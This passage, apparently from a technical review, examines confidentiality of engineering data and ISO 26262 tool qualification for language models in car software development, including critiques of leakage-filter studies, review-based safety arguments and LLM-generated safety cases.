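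The filter depends on correct labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports that some remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the document labels were wrong. Engineers could easily create wrong labels by copying a customer's requirements into a shared template. According to the survey, blocking unauthorised searches also does not control what an authorised user does with the answer.

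A fine-tuned model is harder to control, because nobody can filter its training data by user after training. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes letting people use such a model only if they have access to everything in its training data. Under that rule, if a supplier trained one model on code for five carmakers, very few of its engineers could use it. The supplier could train a separate model for each customer, but each model would have fewer examples to learn from.

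### The rules that apply

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. In a 2023 case involving Scania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. A carmaker that sends repair histories containing these numbers to a model provider therefore generally needs a data-processing contract, and a legal basis for any transfer outside the EU. Replacing the numbers with codes doesn't remove the carmaker's obligations if it keeps the key. A local model avoids the transfer, but the carmaker still needs a lawful reason to use the records. People can also demand deletion of their data in some cases, and data is much easier to delete from a document index than from a fine-tuned model.

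The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data that connected products generate in use. A car's owner or lessee can obtain this data and have it sent to someone else, such as an independent workshop. The carmaker can insist on measures to protect trade secrets. It needs a contract with the user before it uses even the non-personal data, for example to fine-tune a diagnostic model on recordings from customers' cars. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to a supplier's requirements or source code.

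When a carmaker shares confidential documents with a supplier, the non-disclosure agreement matters most, along with TISAX, the car industry's scheme for assessing information security. Carmakers commonly ask suppliers for a TISAX assessment before sharing sensitive documents. Auditors check a supplier's sites against the German car industry association's catalogue of security requirements, which also covers the use of outside IT services. An assessment is evidence that the supplier manages security properly, but it doesn't test whether a particular model or search index leaks data, and it doesn't replace the customer's permission to send documents to a model provider.

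### Whether anyone has measured leakage in car engineering

Automotive studies have mostly assumed that hosting a model locally keeps engineering data confidential. Kirchner and Knoll, for example, ran their model locally for confidentiality, but they tested only the generated code, not the privacy of the set-up. The closest thing to a measurement of leakage seems to be in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (2025), by Byun, Lee and colleagues from Emory University and Hyundai.

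One system uses a local model to write engineering reports. A small filter model first reads each question. If it classifies the question as harmless, the system also asks GPT-4o for technical background. Otherwise, the system sends nothing outside the company.

Korean automotive engineers, with help from Claude, wrote the questions for testing the filter. Of the 191 sensitive questions, 101 named a project. One of the harder questions was why a door bracket had to move and what was wrong with its current position, which reveals a design weakness without naming the car. The filter caught 142 of the sensitive questions, including 100 of the 101 that named a project, so it must have caught only 42 of the 90 that did not.

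Byun and colleagues' filter let through 49 of 191 sensitive questions, so their claim that the approach "prevents data leakage" is wrong. A human expert did little better, missing 45. Engineers may not agree on what counts as sensitive, so asking them to check their own prompts is not a reliable safeguard either.

The test measured which questions the filter would send out, not whether anyone could recover confidential data afterwards. When the researchers tried the whole system on 135 report-writing tasks, the filter classified 34 as safe, but the paper doesn't report how many of those were sensitive. It's also unclear how much the company gains by taking the risk. Human graders preferred the system's reports to those of ordinary RAG, but the system also had reports that an expert had prepared in advance. It retrieved from these for all 135 tasks and used background from GPT-4o for only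 38.

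## Whether AI-assisted work can satisfy safety standards

Running a model in-house protects a company's data, but the company still has to show that the model's errors do not reach the vehicle. ISO 26262 has a general procedure for this in clause 11 of part 8. Companies already apply it to compilers, code generators and test software, and it covers a language model used for the same kinds of work. The draft third edition of part 8 could change the details.

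### Tool confidence levels

Engineers first rate the tool's impact (TI). If a tool malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or cause the tool to miss one, the rating is TI2. If engineers can argue that neither is possible, it is TI1.

They then rate tool error detection (TD), their confidence that some other step will prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

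| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the company must qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that its output is reliable enough for the intended use.

The name "confidence level" is misleading. *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, by Validas, a company that qualifies tools, explains that TCL1 means engineers check everything the tool produces instead of relying on it, not that the tool is of high quality. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) wrongly states that only level 1 is adequate for safety-critical use. A TCL3 tool is also acceptable once the company using it has qualified it.

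A confidence level applies to one use of a tool. According to Bagnara's slides, *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, the company first specifies the tool's identity and configuration, the use case, the environment and the highest ASIL involved. The user is fully responsible for qualification, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021). The supplier can help with a kit that includes the tool's requirements, test reports and a list of its error messages.

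### Two ways to use the same model

Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to write an ASIL D function that rejects engine speeds above 6,000 revolutions per minute. A wrong limit would break a safety requirement, so the assistant is rated TI2. The engineer compares every line with the requirement, a colleague reviews the code, and tests written from the requirement cover 6,000 and 6,001. If the company can justify high confidence that these steps would catch a wrong limit, the detection rating is TD1. The assistant is then TCL1 and needs no qualification, regardless of how often it makes mistakes.

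Now suppose an agent changes 30 files, writes its own tests and merges the changes when those tests pass, while an engineer skims a summary. The impact is still TI2. Nobody has read most of the changed lines, and the agent may have misread a requirement in both the code and the tests, so the company can hardly justify a better rating than TD3. The agent is therefore TCL3 and needs qualification, even if it runs on the same model as the assistant. Independent tests and closer review would improve the rating but use up some of the time saved.

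Validas points out that checking everything by hand at TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool. However, qualifying a language model may not be realistic.

### Why the qualification methods fit poorly

ISO 26262 gives four methods for qualifying a software tool, and its recommendations depend on the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool used on ASIL D work, it most strongly recommends validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard. The other two methods are relying on confidence from earlier use and evaluating how the supplier developed the tool.

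Confidence from use requires a record of how the same tool has performed on comparable work, including any malfunctions. A compiler can build up such a record over years. The provider of a hosted language model may update it every few months, and the old version's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

Evaluating a model's development process requires information about that process, but providers of commercial models keep most of their training data and methods secret. With an open model, a company can inspect the finished parameters, but usually not all the data and decisions behind them.

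General-purpose language models were not developed to a safety standard, and it is unclear how a provider could develop one that way. The certification company exida (2025) lists techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models, including static code analysis and tracing requirements to their implementation. The list concerns AI inside products, but a model used as a tool has the same problem, since nobody can identify the part of it that implements a requirement such as "write correct C".

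Validation means testing the tool against its requirements. This suits a conventional code generator, which accepts only a defined set of diagram blocks. But a language model accepts any text, and its answers vary from run to run. Attarwala and colleagues found that even the order of information in a prompt can affect the output.

Showing that a model is right at least 99.99% of the time takes about 37,000 consecutive successes, by the interval method used earlier for GPT-4o's ten camera runs. ISO 26262 sets no such target for tools, so a company could run all these tests and still not know whether the result was good enough. Settings that make a model's output more repeatable would help with testing but would not ensure that the output is correct.

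### Fixed versions, logs and qualified checkers

A company that runs an open model can keep the same parameters, software and settings for the length of a project. This prevents updates from changing the model partway through and lets the company build up a record of its use. It doesn't show how the model was developed or make validation much easier. With a hosted model, the company can ask for a fixed version but depends on the provider to keep it available.

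*AI in Safety-Critical Engineering*, from the engineering consultancy LHP, recommends treating every new model version as a configuration change and working out the tool confidence level (TCL) for each use instead of assuming TCL1. It also recommends that companies record the prompt, model version, inputs, output and reviewer whenever the model generates something. LHP believes an auditor could then reproduce the result, which is too optimistic if the model's output varies or the provider has withdrawn the version. The record would still show who accepted the code and what information the model had.

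LHP, which sells help with this problem, reports that missing records and weak evidence come up repeatedly in audits of AI-assisted work. It gives no counts or named cases.

Qualifying the tools that check the model's output is more promising than qualifying the model itself. The model stays at TCL1, and the company relies on conventional tools that always apply the same rules. According to Qt Group's *A path towards audit readiness*, the certification body SGS-TÜV Saar has already certified one such tool, Qt's coverage tool Coco, as suitable for verifying C and C++ code up to ASIL D.

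A coverage tool measures which parts of the code the tests have run. If a model misreads a speed limit in the requirement as 6,500 and writes both the function and a test that expects 6,500, the test passes and the coverage is complete. The tool's certificate supports the coverage measurement, but someone still has to check the test against the requirement.

The same problem affects a more ambitious proposal in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* by Validas co-founder Oscar Slotosch (2025). AI tools would design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews. Static analysis and code coverage would check the results, leaving only a few steps for people. Neither check can detect a misread requirement, so people would have to catch one during those few steps. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical, with no practical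 experience behind it.

### The argument that review is enough

Companies often answer doubts about language models by pointing to their existing checks. Vector, which sells test software, says that the AI-generated output of its latest product goes through the same verification as human-written code, according to eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI driven test creation for safety critical software*. A stronger version of this argument runs as follows:

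1. Safety depends on the finished code and the evidence for it, not on who or what wrote the code.
2. Review and testing find the dangerous errors.
3. They still find them when a model produces much more code.
4. The reviewers and checking tools do not share the model's blind spots.
5. Therefore, the model's reliability does not matter.

A model's reliability still matters when its output is checked, unless the checks catch every dangerous error. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, 5% contain a dangerous error, and the checks miss 10% of those errors. Five faulty functions remain. If 20% of the functions contain an error, 20 remain.

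ISO 26262 partly supports the first premise, because an unreliable tool can be classified as TCL1 if the checks are good enough. But the standard also relies on a disciplined development process, and an engineer who accepts a plausible draft may not think through the requirement as they would have to when designing the function themselves.

The second premise has little evidence to support it. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) write in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people do it. No published automotive study seems to have measured how many planted errors reviewers find in generated code.

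The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Annotators in Raeisdanaei and colleagues' hazard study approved scenarios about unrelated systems, and the two engineers who judged explanations of truck failures for Seegers and colleagues often disagreed. Neither task was a code review, but together they show that experts can miss errors in AI output or disagree about it.

Telling reviewers which faults to look for might help. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* lists the most frequent faults in code that six models wrote for four safety-related programming tasks. The models include CodeLlama and GPT-4, so newer ones may fail in different ways.

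The best evidence for the third premise is Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after software firms adopted agents. The reviewers were evidently still finding problems, but the study doesn't show how many they missed. Even a modest drop in their attention could let many more errors through. If the model in the example wrote five times as many functions and the checks missed 20% of the errors instead of 10%, 50 faulty functions would remain instead of five.

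The fourth premise is false when one model writes both the code and its tests, and LHP expects an assessor to reject this. A second model helps less than it seems to if both were trained on similar data, and even human reviewers can adopt a model's mistake if they read its explanation before the requirement. Conventional checkers don't share these weaknesses but have others. At AUMOVIO, where developers can run a separate verification tool on any code, Zinovyeva and colleagues found that the rule checkers rewarded redundant checks.

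Defenders of AI-assisted work can reply that people make mistakes too. Bloomfield (2025), a safety researcher, discusses this in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* and writes that engineers have to justify using AI for now, but may later have to justify not using it. Carmakers don't put their programmers through tool qualification or calculate their error rates. Scania's own gearbox module failed a MISRA C check that Claude Sonnet 4.6's version passed.

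This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban the models, but it contradicts the original conclusion. If AI-assisted work is acceptable because a model makes no more dangerous errors than a programmer, then the model's reliability matters after all. The model's errors also have to be about as easy to find as a programmer's. Reviewers have years of practice with their colleagues' mistakes, and a model's mistakes may look different.

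Graydon and Lehman add that engineers working without a language model could still use other aids, such as a checklist of common mistakes, which might bring some of the same benefit at less risk. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against both relying too much on language models and rejecting them without good reason. They sort uses by the model's autonomy, the impact of an error and how easily people can see what is wrong with the output. By that last measure, reviewing a short function is safer than reviewing a list of hazards, because nothing in the list shows that a hazard is missing.

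The review argument works best with formal proof. A sound proof tool misses no violation of the properties in the specification, so the generator's reliability hardly affects safety for those properties, though it still matters for everything the specification leaves out.

### Safety cases written by language models

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. For brake lights, the main claim might be that the lights come on whenever the driver brakes. Engineers would split this into claims about the pedal sensor, software and lamps, and support each one with test reports. They often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Writing a safety case takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate it.

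Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments, eight of which tested the models' performance. Some tests were quizzes about the notation, whose answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce an argument, or objections to one, that people had already written. In one of these, a model looked for objections to 58 statements about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, and its objections fully matched more than half of those people had written.

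The original arguments were small academic examples published before the models' training ended, so they may have been in the training data. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies did not show the models to be effective. They also doubt that the savings would be large, because thinking through a safety argument is harder than typing it.

*LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, the automotive example by Odu, Belle and Wang, has similar problems. The researchers wrote a 38-element safety case by hand for the part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, that predicts where other road users will go. GPT-4o then wrote its own version five times under each of two conditions.

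Given only a short request, GPT-4o produced versions with an average semantic similarity of 0.21 to the human one, where 1 means the same meaning. The score rose to 0.82 when the model was also given a template, a worked example, formal rules and material the researchers had prepared for their own version. Much of that gain may come from giving the model the contents of the answer. The researchers also asked whether a model could outperform human experts. This measure cannot show that, because an argument better than theirs would lose points for being different.

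The human version is also a doubtful benchmark. Two of the researchers reviewed its first draft themselves, and their ratings agreed only moderately. It requires predicting an obstacle's position with an average error of at most one millimetre, which is unrealistic for a pedestrian who might turn or stop. The researchers had no access to real-time driving and simulation data, and assumed that nobody had detected faulty behaviour in operation. A model that copied the one-millimetre requirement and this assumption would score well.

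Language models can also review safety cases, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) finds that human reviewers are still needed. Parasoft, responding to the NASA report, argues that models can draft safety evidence if companies restrict them to verifiable sources. This would prevent some invented test results but wouldn't ensure that a genuine test report supports the claim it is cited for, which is harder to check. LHP warns that models tend to draft arguments that resemble typical safety arguments instead of explaining the reasons behind a particular design.

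Bloomfield suggests another drawback. The struggle to write a safety case can hinder people, but it may also help them produce a good one. An engineer who can't find evidence for a claim may discover that a test is missing. If a model fills the gap with fluent text, the engineer loses that chance to find the problem.

### AI inside the vehicle

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that is part of the vehicle, not AI used to develop it. UL Solutions' *AIML safety critical systems* describes the standard's scope as the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate output from AI elements in the vehicle. That includes a neural network that recognises pedestrians but not a C function that a language model wrote, because the car runs the function without the model. Engineers can review, trace and test that function like any other.

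The two subjects overlap when engineers use tools to build an AI element, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on development tools. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under the standard, for the management processes of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng's research and development centre. That certificate isn't evidence that Dongfeng, or anyone else, can safely use a language model to write brake software.

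### Whether any AI-generated work has passed an assessment

For functions with high safety ratings, ISO 26262 requires a functional safety assessment by someone sufficiently independent of the development team. The assessor judges whether the work and its evidence are adequate. No published study seems to have put AI-generated work through such an assessment.

The nearest examples are Nouri and colleagues' blind review of a generated hazard analysis, Amilon and colleagues' proof of a generated gearbox module, and Zyberaj and colleagues' generated test in a production car. All three were experiments, not formal assessments. AUMOVIO's developers worked on production code, but it is unknown whether the assistant's output went into a product. Kirchner and Knoll claimed compliance based on their own checks, without an outside assessor.

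Carmakers rarely publish their assessment reports, so they may have assessed AI-assisted work privately. GM will need safety evidence for its largely AI-generated driving software before the planned launch in 2028.

A European project, AI4SDV, is now working on the problem. It has more than 50 partners, including Valeo, Infineon, AUMOVIO and a Mercedes-Benz subsidiary, and runs from September 2026 to October 2029, according to HLRS's *AI4SDV*. The partners want to build an open set of AI tools for developing vehicle software. They expect AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term. They aim to reduce errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%, according to idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026).

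Fraunhofer IESE does much of the safety research. Its researchers are studying how AI can extract safety information from standards, trace the effects of a change and link the parts of a safety case. They are also studying how engineers can review and correct the results. Jan Reich, head of the institute's safety engineering department, says that faster development is of little use if it then takes months to bring the safety case up to date.

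Using AI to speed up the safety case as well would shorten that delay, but a misreading of the standard could then affect both the software and the argument that it is safe. The project's headline targets cover speed, the share of tasks that AI supports and the number of early errors. A more direct test would be to submit one AI-assisted function to an independent assessor and publish what the assessor rejected.
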